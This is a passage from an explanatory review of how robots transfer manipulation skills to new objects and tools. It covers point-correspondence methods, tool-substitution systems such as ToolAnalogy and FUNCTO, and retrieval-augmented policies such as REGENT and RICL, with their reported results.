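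A smaller region gives fewer points to match, and matching each point separately can scatter neighbouring points across the new object. *SemAnCorr* (Dong, Baron and colleagues, 2026) uses a few confident matches between parts to work out where every other point on the surface should go. The system renders a 3D model of each object from many sides. A pretrained image network describes each patch of the surface, and the system groups the patches into six regions, such as a handle or a spout.

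The system then looks for three pairs of regions to serve as anchors. Two kettles are similar all over, so it first subtracts each object's average description, leaving what distinguishes each region from the rest. A pair scores high if each region matches the other clearly better than any alternative. If two handles have a similarity of 0.8 and the next best match for either is 0.3, the pair scores 0.5. The system also rotates and shifts one object to check whether the paired regions line up. Each region can appear in only one pair, much like the one-to-one matching of objects in structure-mapping theory.

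To extend the match to the rest of the surface, the system uses a functional map. Dong and Zhi (2026), in *Affordance Transfer Across Object Instances via Semantically Anchored Functional Map*, an earlier version of this work, explain that such a map matches patterns on the two surfaces. A pattern might be 1 on the handle and 0 elsewhere, and the map turns it into a pattern that marks the handle of the other object. We can describe any smooth pattern approximately as a mixture of a few basic ones, much as a sound is a mixture of tones. SemAnCorr starts with 30 basic patterns per object, so the map $C$ is a 30 by 30 table of numbers:

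$$C = \arg\min_{C}\ \lVert \Phi_2\,C - \Phi_1 \rVert^2$$

Each row of $\Phi_1$ holds the values of the first object's basic patterns at one anchor point, and the same row of $\Phi_2$ holds the values of the second object's patterns at the matching point. Because the basic patterns vary slowly over the surface, neighbouring points on one object tend to match neighbouring points on the other. The system then refines the match with more patterns while keeping the anchors fixed.

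One system stores a skill as the region the gripper touched, the hand's pose there and the movement that followed. It finds the matching region on the new object, rotates the hand to fit, and uses a grasp planner to choose a workable grasp nearby. The movement stays the same relative to the grasp. The regions have to match neatly because the robot needs to know which direction to act in as well as where to act.

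Dong and colleagues tested five skills on a real robot, each with one demonstration, one new object and ten attempts. They compared SemAnCorr with D3Fields, which matches each point separately by its features.

| Demonstration | New object | D3Fields | SemAnCorr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling a banana | Another banana | 7 | 8 |
| Opening a pen | A marker | 9 | 9 |
| Pouring from a kettle | A toy cup | 3 | 7 |
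| Twisting open a water bottle | Another bottle | 1 | 7 |
| Cutting with scissors | A nail clipper | 3 | 6 |

On a benchmark of 3D models, D3Fields put 84.6% of points on the right part and SemAnCorr 90.8%. This gap is much smaller than the one in the last three rows. D3Fields often found the right part of the object but got the direction wrong. Most of SemAnCorr's remaining failures came from a poor fit between the real object and its 3D model, which another program reconstructs from a single view.

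Each skill was tested on only one new object, so the tests are little evidence of how reliably pouring would transfer to other cups. The system also requires a model in one connected piece, so it ignores a knob that is a separate part. Unlike most retrieval methods, it gives a rough sign that two objects may be too different. Scissors had an average anchor score of 0.72 with other scissors, 0.47 with pliers and 0.23 with microwaves. Dong and colleagues do not claim that this score predicts success, but a robot could use it to decide when to ask for help.

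### When both objects are new

Hanging a mug on a rack depends on the shapes of the mug and the rack, and both may differ from those in the demonstration. The robot has to put the new handle on the new peg.

*Neural Descriptor Fields* (2021) describes a method for handling one new object of a familiar kind, such as a mug. A network learns to reconstruct the 3D shapes of many mugs, and in the process learns to give every point in or around a mug a list of numbers that depends on where the point lies relative to the mug's shape. The list stays the same when the mug moves or turns. Given 5 to 10 demonstrations of a grasp, the robot searches around the new mug for the hand pose whose numbers match those in the demonstrations.

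R-NDF, described in *SE(3)-Equivariant Relational Rearrangement with Neural Descriptor Fields* (2023), extends this method to pairs of objects. It attaches a small coordinate frame to the relevant part of each object, such as the handle and the peg. It then finds both frames on the new objects and moves one object until the frames line up as they did in the demonstrations. This applies the rigid formula to parts instead of whole objects. R-NDF also needs only 5 to 10 demonstrations, plus one 3D point marked by a person. According to *Shelving, Stacking, Hanging* (2023), its main weakness is that the matching tends to fail when the network reconstructs a shape badly, as happened in scenes with several racks, bookshelves or cabinets.

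In *One-Shot Cross-Geometry Skill Transfer through Part Decomposition*, Thompson, Biza and Konidaris (2026) argue that one model of a whole mug has to cover too many combinations of cup and handle. They train a simple shape model for each kind of part, using only 5 to 10 examples. From a single demonstration, they record pairs of points where parts of the two objects come close, such as the inside of the handle and the top of the peg, and then find the corresponding points on the new parts.

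Modelling an object's parts separately loses some information. Without its handle, for example, a cup is nearly symmetrical, so the model can't determine which way it faces. Thompson and colleagues therefore label the points on each part that lie nearest to the neighbouring part. These labels show which side of the cup the handle belongs on.

The relations between parts can also conflict. If the new rack's peg is 5 cm higher, the mug can keep its old position relative to the peg or to the foot of the trunk, but not both, as with the ladle in the taller pot. The method tries every combination of part relations on the demonstration and keeps the one that best reproduces the demonstrated placement. For a new mug and rack, it uses only those relations.

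This is a sensible way to choose, but one demonstration is weak evidence. On the original mug and rack, the relation to the peg and the relation to the trunk both fit the correct placement, so the choice depends partly on which one the program can reconstruct more accurately. Only a second demonstration with a different rack would show which one matters. In simulated tests of hanging mugs and placing bowls on mugs, the method handled a wider range of shapes than earlier methods. It also worked on real teapots, which the usual collections of 3D models hardly cover. A person has to specify the kinds of parts in advance, and new objects have to consist of the same parts.

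### Using the matches as training data

A robot that follows a transferred path without visual feedback can't recover if the match was slightly wrong. *AffordGen* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the matches to generate training data for a policy that relies on visual feedback as it moves. GRAFT, the part-matching system, also generates training data this way.

AffordGen starts from one demonstration and marks two points on the object: where the gripper holds it, such as a teapot's handle, and where it acts on something else, such as the spout. It finds the corresponding points on many other 3D models by comparing image features from several viewpoints. It then shifts the grasping motion to fit the new handle and the pouring motion to fit the new spout, rather than applying the same rigid movement to both, and plans a path between them.

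Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples for each of four simulated tasks: pouring from a teapot, hanging a mug, cutting with a knife and putting shoes on a rack. The resulting policies beat the best competing method by an average of 24.1% in simulation and 24.3% on real tasks, including on objects that were not in the generated data. Adding more kinds of objects helped at first, but beyond a certain point the policies did worse on new objects.

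## Choosing and using an unfamiliar tool

Suppose the ladle is missing again and the counter is full of other things. The robot must choose a substitute and change its scooping motion to suit it. These problems are connected because an object is a good substitute only if this particular arm can scoop with it. For example, a mug works if the gripper stays out of the beans, but a cast-iron pan doesn't work if the arm can't lift it.

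Most researchers have studied how a robot should move a tool and have let a person choose the tool. Even the motion is hard to work out, because a mug can serve as several tools. Its rim can scoop and pour, its flat bottom can hammer, and its side can sweep crumbs off a counter. Aligning a new mug's handle with an old one's doesn't determine which of these surfaces the robot should use as a ladle.

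### One round of corrections

In Fitzgerald's early experiments with a longer scoop, a person had to type in where the robot's hand should go. *Human-guided Trajectory Adaptation for Tool Transfer* (Fitzgerald, Short and colleagues, 2019) replaced the typing with a method called transfer by correction. A teacher first guides the arm through a task with one tool, and the robot records 7 to 12 key poses. The experimenters then put a different tool in the gripper. The robot tries the old motion and pauses at each key pose, and the teacher moves the hand to where it should be. Each pause gives the robot a pair of poses, the one from the old motion and the corrected one.

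The robot then looks for a single change that explains all the pairs. If $t_a$ is the position of the hand with the old tool and $r_a$ its orientation, the pose with the new tool is

$$p_b = \langle\, t_a + \hat t,\;\; r_a \cdot \hat r \,\rangle$$

Here $\hat t$ is a fixed translation and $\hat r$ is a fixed rotation. This formula adjusts the motion to a change in what the hand is holding, whereas the rigid formula for a moved pot adjusts it to a change in the scene.

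The robot estimates the shift and the turn in two ways, because tasks constrain a tool differently. Hooking a box depends mostly on the angle of the hook. In tasks like this, the corrections share roughly the same turn, and their shifts lie along a line. Sweeping depends mostly on where the bristles are, and the hand can swing around them. The corrections then form an arc, and the robot estimates its centre:

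$$\hat c = \arg\min_{c} \sum_i D(c;\, a_i, n_i)^2$$

Each correction $i$ defines a ray that starts at $a_i$, the shift of the hand, and points in the direction $n_i$, which comes from the hand's turn. $D$ is the distance from the point $c$ to that ray, so $\hat c$ is the point where the rays come closest to meeting. When fitting either model, the robot ignores corrections that don't fit the pattern, such as those made while the hand was crossing empty space and its exact pose didn't matter. It then uses whichever of the two models fits more tightly.

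Fitzgerald and colleagues tested three tasks: sweeping pom-poms off a box, hooking a box to pull it closer, and hammering a peg. Each task had demonstrations with three tools, including a paintbrush and a hammer. The replacement tools were a scrub-brush and a mug, making 18 combinations of task, old tool and new tool.

| Where the robot used the corrections | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, better of the two models | 18 | At least 85% of the best possible performance in 83% |
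| Same task, model chosen by the robot | 18 | At least 85% of the best possible performance in 72% |
| A different task with the same new tool | 36 | Better than the uncorrected motion in 27.8% |
| A different task, working surfaces arranged alike on both tools | 22 | Better than the uncorrected motion in 41% |

The 83% figure depends on somebody picking the better model afterwards, so 72% is the fairer figure for a robot on its own. Both come from an easy test, since the objects were in the same places as before and the teacher had just corrected the robot on the same task with the same tool. The result shows that one shift and one turn can often summarize a dozen corrections, which is useful but far from handling a new situation.

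The method mostly failed on the different tasks, which are the real test of transfer. With the mug, the corrected motion did slightly worse on average than the uncorrected old motion. Performance improved in nine of the 22 cases where the two tools had their working surfaces arranged alike, but in only one of the other 14.

The arrangement of a tool's parts affects whether a correction for one task also works for another. The robot sweeps with a paintbrush's bristles and hammers with the opposite end, so it has to give the brush a half-turn between the two tasks. It sweeps with the side of a mug and hammers with the bottom, which takes only about a quarter-turn. A correction that makes the robot sweep properly with the mug will therefore leave the mug facing the wrong way for hammering. Corrections from scooping might carry over to pouring, because both tasks use the same part of each tool,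 the edge of the ladle's bowl or the rim of the mug.

The published formula shifts the hand in the same direction throughout the motion, which is a problem for scooping. Suppose the hand is 30 cm from the scooping edge with a ladle and 8 cm with a mug. When the mug replaces the ladle, the hand has to be 22 cm lower at the point where the ladle was pointing down into the pot, but 22 cm to the side where the ladle was level to keep the beans in. No single shift does both, so the method probably suits sweeping better than scooping, which Fitzgerald and colleagues did not test.

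Fitzgerald, Goel and Thomaz (2021), in *Modeling and Learning Constraints for Creative Tool Use*, added a simulated experiment on how precisely a robot has to hold a tool. They took successful motions for hooking, lifting and sweeping with a hammer, a mug and a spatula, then changed how the tool sat in the gripper by up to 1 cm along each of three axes and about 11 degrees around each, giving 729 variations for each pairing of tool and task.

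The spatula failed almost completely in about 35% of the variations on each task, and the mug in only 3% to 4%. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the mug did well because it is small. A tilt of 11 degrees moves the tip of a 30 cm ladle by about 6 cm, but a rim 10 cm from the hand by only 2 cm. The hammer failed in about 10% of variations when hooking or sweeping and in 45% when lifting, where it touched the bar with one corner. So a robot that gets a mug's position slightly wrong is more likely to succeed than one that makes the same mistake with a ladle, at least if a broad surface of the tool touches the object.

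### Three points from one video

FUNCTO, the system that learns from one video, doesn't need a teacher for each new tool, but it has to find the grasp, centre and function points itself. The grasp point is where the person's hand overlaps the tool in the frame in which they pick it up. The centre comes from the tool's 3D shape. The function point is harder to find because some tools, such as a mug pouring into a bowl, never touch their target, and others hide their function point at the moment of contact. FUNCTO goes back to a frame just before the interaction, marks numbered points around the tool's outline, and asks a vision-language model to choose one.

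To find the same points on a new tool, the system gives the vision-language model the marked picture of the old tool and prompts it for the matching region. A second network, trained to match points between images, then picks the exact spot. Tang and colleagues tested this on 150 pictures, each 1,280 pixels wide, in which five volunteers had marked the right point. Using both networks, FUNCTO came within 45 pixels of the mark in 94% of the pictures. Without the old tool as a reference, the vision-language model did so in 53%. It could find a sensible place to pour from, but often not the one used in the video.

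Once the points match, FUNCTO sets the new tool's pose in three steps. It puts the new function point where the old tool's was. It turns the new tool until the plane through its three points faces the same way as the old tool's. Then it rotates the tool within that plane until the line from centre to function point has the same direction as on the old tool, and the vision-language model adjusts this last angle. The method fails if the three points lie on one line, because they then don't define a plane. Tang and colleagues consider this rare among everyday tools.

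The table breaks the results down by function, with ten attempts per tool. It gives one combined figure for the four unfamiliar tools. Two of these are from the same category as the tool in the video, and two are from another. ACT had the best average result among the trained policies.

| Function | FUNCTO, tool from the video in a new position | FUNCTO, unfamiliar tools | ACT, unfamiliar tools |
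|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 90% | 80% | 17.5% |
| Cutting | 90% | 82.5% | 40% |
| Scooping | 70% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| Brushing | 80% | 75% | 32.5% |
| Pounding | 90% | 82.5% | 25% |

FUNCTO's performance dropped very little when the tool changed. Its success rate at scooping rose, though with ten attempts on the familiar tool this could easily be chance.

The comparison with other one-video methods reveals more about the matching itself, because Tang and colleagues gave them all the same execution system. All of them succeeded in more than 70% of trials with the tool from the video. With unfamiliar tools, FUNCTO succeeded in 79.5% of trials, and the next best, DINOBot's method of matching patches that look alike, succeeded in 57.5%. The DINOBot method struggled with a teapot after a video of a mug, because the teapot has its handle on top and a long spout. It also struggled with a small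 hammer after a video of a large mallet, because it put the hammer's head in the wrong place relative to the nail.

### Matching by shape

*Rapidly Learning Generalizable and Robot-Agnostic Tool-Use Skills* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2021) describes TRI-STAR, an earlier system that matches 3D shapes without a language model. It learns each task from 20 simulated demonstrations and sorts tasks by what happens to the object the tool acts on. Stirring leaves the bowl where it is, a screw moves along one fixed axis, and a pushed block can end up anywhere. The robot uses these categories to adapt its motion. For example, it stirs in smaller circles in a smaller bowl, and it chooses where to push a block according to where the block should go.

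When the tool changes, TRI-STAR tries two alignments and keeps the one that gives the closer match. The first stretches the new tool to fill the old tool's bounding box and compares the whole shapes. The second cuts the tool into segments and aligns only the part used for the task, without distorting it. Two ladles should match well as whole shapes. With the mug, comparing parts probably makes more sense, because stretching a mug to fill a ladle's long, thin box would produce a shape that looks little like either.

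Qin and colleagues tested three substitute tools per task, and replaced the object that the tool acts on at the same time.

| Task and measure | Familiar tool | Substitutes | Substitutes, touching at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping, rating from 0 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Cutting, share of the intended cut | 98.6% | 78.3% | 6.7% |
| Pushing, distance from the goal | 3.4 cm | 4.3 cm | 29.4 cm |

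In the scooping test with the familiar tool, the robot had to scoop a rubber duck out of packing material and earned half a point if it brought up only the packing. The drop from 0.95 to 0.78 is modest. But the last column is a weak comparison, since few people would expect a tool to work if the robot touches the object with a random part of it. A method that copied the old hand motion or matched only whole shapes would have been a stronger baseline.

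The three methods ask for different kinds of help.

| | Transfer by correction | TRI-STAR | FUNCTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn a task | One guided demonstration per tool | 20 simulated demonstrations | One video of a person |
| To use a new tool | A round of corrections | A full 3D scan | One picture with depth |
| What decides the match | The teacher | Similarity of shape | Three points with the same roles |

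Qin and colleagues count the corrections as a disadvantage of Fitzgerald's method, which is fair if the robot has to work alone. But a teacher would see before the first correction that the beans would fall through a slotted spoon. TRI-STAR considers only geometry, and a slotted spoon has almost exactly the geometry of a ladle, so the system would align the two very well and then lose the beans.

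### Finding out what makes a tool work

In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) at Brown University present ToolAnalogy, a system that chooses which tool to use. They start by asking which properties of the old tool could change without stopping it from working. A robot that can answer this for the ladle can use the answer to test a mug, a shoe or any other object as a replacement.

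The robot must already be able to do the task with one tool. It models that tool and the scene in a physics simulator, then works through four steps.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sees a picture of the task and a description of the motion, and lists properties of the tool that could "make or break" the task. The system runs it ten times and keeps the six properties with the most votes. For a hockey stick, these include the length of the shaft and the angle between shaft and blade.
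2. A shape editor makes altered versions of the tool, with a longer shaft or a flatter blade. The simulator can also make the tool heavier.
3. The simulated robot tries the task with each version, changing one property at a time. If success hardly changes when a property does, the system drops that property.
4. The robot tests combinations of the remaining properties and records the range in which the tool works.

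Dropping properties early saves a lot of work. With four values for each property, six properties give 4,096 combinations and four properties give 256.

Wilson and colleagues' program for the medical kit also tried imagined objects in simulation, but it changed their properties at random. ToolAnalogy changes them one at a time, so it can attribute a failure to a particular property. It can then report why it rejected an object, for example that a stick is too short.

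To judge a real object, the robot takes one picture with depth and edits the model of the old tool until it resembles the new object as closely as possible. It changes only the properties that matter. The measure of resemblance is the Chamfer distance between two clouds of points, $P$ with $n$ points and $Q$ with $m$:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x \in P}\min_{y \in Q}\lVert x-y\rVert \;+\; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{y \in Q}\min_{x \in P}\lVert x-y\rVert$$

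For every point in each cloud, the program finds the nearest point in the other cloud, and it averages these distances in both directions. If the best-fitting hockey stick has a 70 cm shaft, the robot assumes the object does too and checks whether that length is in the working range. The points where the robot grasps the tool and where the tool does its work move with the edits. At the end, the robot shifts them to the nearest points on the real object.

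### How well it chose

Akbulut and colleagues tested three tasks. A robot arm had to pull a puck into reach with something other than a toy hockey stick, and scoop candies from a bowl with something other than a wooden spoon. A four-legged robot had to step onto an object to reach a high shelf. The candidate objects, 7 for pulling, 9 for scooping and 8 for stepping, included crowbars, selfie sticks, a toy shoe and a laundry basket. A real robot tried the task with every candidate to find out which worked. If $n$ of them did, a method's score is the share of those $n$ that it ranked in its top $n$.

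| Method | What it had to go on | Pulling | Scooping | Stepping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAnalogy | Properties tested in simulation | 90% | 40% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | A picture of all the objects | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with geometry | The picture and data from 3D models | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3 | Image features | 50% | 0% | – |
| MAGIC | Image features and local curvature | 50% | 0% | – |
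| CoTDet | A network that detects objects suited to a task | 50% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Full simulation | A 3D model of every candidate | 100% | 50% | 100% |

ToolAnalogy beat every method that didn't have full models of the candidates, except on stepping, where CoTDet did equally well. Stepping onto a stool or low platform is a familiar use that a network trained on ordinary photographs can recognize. DINOv3 and MAGIC have no stepping score because they work by matching contact points, which that task doesn't use.

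The percentages are coarse. Their averages and spreads over ten runs are consistent with only two workable objects each for pulling and scooping, and three for stepping. If so, ToolAnalogy found one of the two workable scoops in eight runs and neither in the other two. Even the full simulation found only one of them, so a better match between the real objects and the edited spoon could hardly have helped. The toy shoe, which bends, and the metal spoon, whose weight is unevenly distributed, both behaved differently in reality than the simulator predicted.

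With the same numbers of workable objects, a random ranking would score about 29% for pulling, 22% for scooping and 38% for stepping. GPT-5.2 scored lower on all three tasks, so it must have consistently preferred objects that don't work. Akbulut and colleagues give the example of the iron crowbars, which are long and hooked but too heavy for the arm. The pulling prompts describe the motion but not how much the arm can lift or what the objects weigh, so a person given the same picture and description might well have chosen a crowbar too. The scores show that GPT-5.2 couldn't infer the robot's limits, but not what it would have chosen if it had been told them.

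The same model was much better at proposing properties, missing over ten runs only about 4% of those that turned out to matter. GPT-5.2 was good at listing what could go wrong with a tool, but poor at judging whether it would go wrong with a particular object and robot. Much of ToolAnalogy's advantage comes from using the model for the first task and the simulator for the second.

Akbulut and colleagues show examples of transferred contact points but give no scores. Matching by image features put the points in the wrong places on a selfie stick and a cardboard bowl. MAGIC, which also relies on places where the surface curves sharply, failed on a plastic cup, the object in the test most like our mug. ToolAnalogy misplaced the points only on an iron crowbar, which it had already rejected for its weight. The examples are encouraging, but we can't estimate from them how often a robot would succeed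 with the transferred points.

### People, hollow objects and slots

Akbulut and colleagues also asked 22 people which properties matter. The participants saw the same picture and description as GPT-5.2, along with its 12 candidate properties, and a property counted if more than half of the participants chose it. The overlap with ToolAnalogy's list was 83% for pulling, 86% for scooping and 66% for stepping. Some of the disagreement arose because people chose two names for nearly the same property. People also chose friction, which the system doesn't consider because a robot can't estimate it from a picture.

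The participants chose properties rather than tools, so this comparison doesn't show whether people would have picked the right scoop. They also worked from GPT-5.2's list, so the experiment could not reveal a relevant property missing from that list.

Hollow objects cause a different problem. To judge a coffee table as a step, the robot stretches a solid box until it resembles the table, which has nothing between its legs. If the table is 60 cm wide and 40 cm high, the point in the middle of the box's side lies 20 cm from the nearest part of the table. Many such points raise the Chamfer distance, and a flatter box that fits only the tabletop can score better. The robot then gets the height wrong, which is the property it most needs to know.

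For these objects the system falls back on the vision-language model, but gives it an easier question. The system draws the object between the smallest and largest boxes that worked in simulation, and the model judges whether, for instance, the object's height lies between theirs. This takes about 134 seconds per object. When used for every object, this method was less accurate than the edited models, because the vision-language model often missed small differences in angle or thickness.

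The system can also miss a property altogether. For scooping, it tested the length and thickness of the handle, its angle to the head, and the length, width and curvature of the head. A slotted spoon could pass on all six, even though candies would fall through it. The simulator can show this, but slots were not among the proposed properties, so the shape editor never made a slotted spoon to test. If a tool fails in reality, the robot can ask GPT-5.2 for more properties and repeat the procedure, though the shape editor or the simulator can't handle about 14% of the properties the model proposes.

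Setting up the system also takes some care, because the program that divides an object into parts succeeded only about two thirds of the time. It treated one hockey stick model from the internet as a single piece until somebody painted the tip a different colour. The robot does most of its simulating before it needs the new tool, so judging an object then takes about 12 seconds for pulling or scooping and about two minutes for stepping.

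### Letting a language model decide

The simplest way to choose a tool is to ask a language model, as researchers have done since 2023. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023) describes RoboTool, which uses a language model in four roles. The Analyzer picks out the facts that decide whether a task is feasible, the Planner proposes how to use the objects, the Calculator calculates the numbers for each movement, and the Coder writes the program that runs the robot. RoboTool did better than four simpler versions on benchmark tasks that required choosing a tool, using several in sequence or making one.

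Other software gave RoboTool a description of the scene and a list of the points where the robot could grasp each object. According to Akbulut and colleagues, RoboTool also received the sizes and physical properties of the objects and the limits of the robot. The old complaint about hand-made descriptions applies here too. Being given these facts may explain why RoboTool chose workable tools when GPT-5.2, a later model, did not. For example, if the input states that a crowbar weighs 4 kg and the arm can lift 3 kg, the model only has to compare two numbers.

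As of late 2026, some robots gather such facts as they work. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, an Apple system in which a general AI model controls the arm directly. The model looks at camera images, writes a little code, moves the arm, looks again and revises its plan. It is given no ready-made skills for grasping or pushing, and no demonstrations.

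In one episode, somebody asked the robot to put a mustard bottle in a bowl, but the bottle was out of reach. The model calculated that the gripper would stop 4 cm short of the cap. It used a wooden spoon lying nearby to tip the bottle towards the robot, put the spoon down, and picked up the bottle by its cap. Nothing in its instructions mentioned using objects as tools. This is much closer to the ladle problem than anything in FUNCTO's tests, because the robot noticed that it needed a tool and found one.

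It is also a single example. Using an object as a tool isn't in the list of skills that Bagherieh and colleagues counted over 1,200 simulated episodes, perhaps because those tasks seldom called for it. Two of their real-robot tasks provide better evidence. Told to push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula, the robot succeeded in all nine attempts, while two strong trained policies failed in all of theirs. The instruction named the spatula, so this result is evidence about using a tool but not about choosing one. The robot also poured cubes onto a plate successfully in seven of nine attempts and spilled some in the other two. Over 12 tasks, it succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts.

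The robot is still slow. A successful attempt with the spatula took ten minutes on average, and for about eight of those minutes the arm was idle while the model reasoned.

A robot that watches what happens can recover from some bad choices. If the mug comes up empty, it can try another angle or object, whereas FUNCTO carries out a fixed plan. ToolAnalogy also moves on to its next candidate after a failure, but it first filters out the objects that the simulator rejects. This filtering matters when a failed attempt has serious consequences. Spilling beans is a nuisance, but lifting a pan that is too heavy could damage the arm. AMP1 checks whether the arm can reach a pose and can detect a slipped grasp, but Bagherieh and colleagues don't report how often it picks an object that can't do the job.

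GPT-5.2's poor scores are probably a bad guide to what current models would choose. With the same AMP1 setup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2% of attempts on 120 simulated tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8%. Akbulut and colleagues' 24 objects would be a good test for the newer models because a real robot has already tried all of them. Stating the arm's weight limit in half of the prompts would also show whether a model picks the crowbar because of poor judgement or only because it wasn't given the limit.

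## Policies that act from retrieved or absorbed examples

MT3, the system that learned a thousand tasks in a day, retrieves a demonstration, estimates how the object has moved and replays the recorded motion. A neural policy can instead take the remembered episode as an extra input, alongside the camera image, and output an action directly. The policy's weights don't change, so a robot could use an episode it recorded a minute ago. But the network isn't required to match the old scene to the new one, and it may copy the episode or ignore it.

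Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has an older version of this idea called episodic control. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed it in 2007 to explain how animals can act sensibly after only a few experiences, by repeating what worked before. In 2016 researchers at DeepMind built a version that played video games. For each action, it stored the situations in which it had taken that action and the best total score that followed each one. In a new situation, it averaged each action's scores from the most similar stored situations and chose the action with the highest average. It learned faster than deep networks at first, though the networks often overtook it with more practice. It stored only its own play in one game, so it started every new game with an empty memory.

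### Copying the nearest action and correcting the copy

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, wanted an agent that could use a few demonstrations of a game or robot task it had never practised. They started with "Retrieve and Play", a method that involves no learning. At each moment, it finds the demonstrated state closest to the present one and takes the action the demonstrator took there. REGENT adds a network to this method in four steps.

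1. It retrieves the 19 stored states closest to the present one. For Atari games, an image network first turns the screen into 512 numbers. For simulated robots, REGENT compares sensor readings directly.
2. It puts these states in order, closest first, each with its action and the reward before it, and adds the present state at the end.
3. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, reads this sequence and proposes an action.
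4. REGENT blends the proposal with the action from the closest stored state.

The blend is

$$\pi(s) = e^{-\lambda d}\,a' + (1 - e^{-\lambda d})\,\pi_\theta(s, c)$$

Here $a'$ is the action stored with the closest state, and $\pi_\theta(s,c)$ is the action the transformer outputs from the present state $s$ and the retrieved examples $c$. The distance $d$ to the closest state runs from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The stored action gets 90% of the weight at a distance of 0.01, 37% at 0.1, and only 5% at 0.3.

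Sridhar and colleagues trained REGENT on 14.5 million steps from 145 games and simulated robot tasks, always retrieving from a different demonstration than the one it was learning to continue. They then gave it demonstrations from environments not used in training. In these new environments, REGENT beat its main competitor, JAT, an openly available reproduction of DeepMind's general agent Gato. It did so even when JAT had trained on five to ten times as much data and then trained further on the new demonstrations. Retrieve and Play also beat JAT, but REGENT consistently did better than Retrieve and Play. Giving JAT retrieved examples only at test time helped a little, so most of the benefit came from training with retrieved examples.

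The tests required more than exact replay, because the Atari and ProcGen games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, which never happened in the demonstrations. But all the new environments came from the same families of games and tasks as the training environments. REGENT performed poorly on Space Invaders and Stargunner, where a game lasts about ten times as long as in Pong, and with two simulated robot bodies it had not controlled before.

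Without the blend, REGENT did no better in new environments than an agent acting at random. The transformer had evidently learned only to correct a copied action, which is easier than learning a general way to work out an action from the examples. A robot that worked like this would copy the action from whichever stored scene looked closest and rely on the transformer to correct it, with no explicit step for detecting that the pot had moved 10 cm.

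Sridhar and colleagues also prove a limit on how far REGENT can fall short of the demonstrator in a task of $H$ steps with a fixed set of actions:

$$\text{shortfall} \le \min\{H,\; H^2(1 - e^{-\lambda d_{\max}})\}$$

The distance $d_{\max}$ is measured from the least well covered state to its nearest demonstration. More demonstrations reduce it, and they generally improved the results. But the formula gives only a weak guarantee. In a task of 100 steps, the second term is smaller than $H$ only if $d_{\max}$ is below about 0.001, so the demonstrations would have to cover almost everything that can happen.

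### Adding a memory to a pretrained robot policy

Most general robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. In *RICL*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave an existing VLA, π0-FAST-DROID, a REGENT-style memory. They recorded 20 demonstrations of each of 20 simple tasks, such as moving a cup or putting a block in a bowl, and trained the model on them with four retrieved examples in its input. This taught it to use retrieved examples in general, so a person can teach it a new task just by recording some demonstrations, without changing its weights.

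The eight test tasks, such as dragging a squeegee or putting a bagel in a toaster, involved unfamiliar objects, motions or scenes. The robot had 20 demonstrations of each task and attempted each one ten times.

| Complete successes | No training on the new tasks | Further training on the 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.5% | 31.7% |
| RICL | 31.3% | 61.7% |

Consulting the demonstrations worked as well as training the original model on them, and doing both worked best. But with only five demonstrations, RICL began to behave like the original model and once moved an apple instead of the plate under it. Sridhar and colleagues put the minimum at about ten demonstrations. RICL also couldn't handle large changes of camera position or scene, or motions far from picking and placing, such as a tennis forehand.

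RICL's success depends only partly on which examples it is given. In *When Does Retrieval Help?*, Liu, Köster and colleagues (2026) trained RICL for LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and compared four ways of choosing its four examples. Choosing by similarity of camera image gave 40% success over 250 attempts, and choosing by similarity in the VLA's own features gave 40.4%. Random examples still gave 26%, although only one in 25 came from the right task. Much of RICL's success therefore came from the network's training and the instruction, and good examples added about 14 percentage points.

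The search was also less accurate while the robot was attempting a task than in a test with recorded data. When Liu and colleagues searched with states from an expert's demonstration, 87% of the examples chosen by image came from the right task, compared with 52% when they used states the robot had reached by itself. An example from the wrong task can still be useful, since putting tomato sauce in a basket is a good guide to putting milk in one. However, some tasks look alike but need different endings, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and putting it on top of the same cabinet.

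*ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves short phases instead of whole demonstrations. A vision-language model cuts about 11,200 recordings into roughly 140,000 pieces and labels each one, for example "push the drawer closed". During an attempt, a planner decides which phase comes next, and the system retrieves three pieces for it. If the task is to move beans from a pot to a bowl, these might be three ways of entering a pot, and later three ways of tipping a load into a bowl.

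Similar pictures can require different movements, so Yang and colleagues trained the retriever on motion. Among pieces with similar labels, it learned to prefer the one whose hand path was closest to the correct path, even if the two movements differed in speed. After this training, the retriever ranked the best available piece first in 71% of test searches, up from 28%.

Yang and colleagues also had to keep the network from predicting the next number in a movement from the previous numbers alone. The network writes movements as text, so it can continue a row of digits without using information about the scene. During training, they therefore blanked out some of the digits in the movement the network was learning to write. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-arm tasks, the system succeeded in 60.4% of attempts with this change and 10.7% without it, with the same retrieved pieces in both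 cases. The published score for a similar model without any examples is 34.6%, so badly used examples can apparently be worse than none. Yang and colleagues caution that their results don't show what the network does differently after this change.

The 60.4% benchmark result isn't evidence of transfer to new tasks, because the benchmark's objects and layouts may also have appeared in training. The 1,000 trials on a real two-armed robot are better evidence because they used new objects and layouts, though the skills were familiar, such as grasping, sorting and placing things in drawers. ICI-VLA succeeded in 83.2% of trials, compared with 66.4% for π0, a widely used VLA without retrieval.

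### Learning from one example

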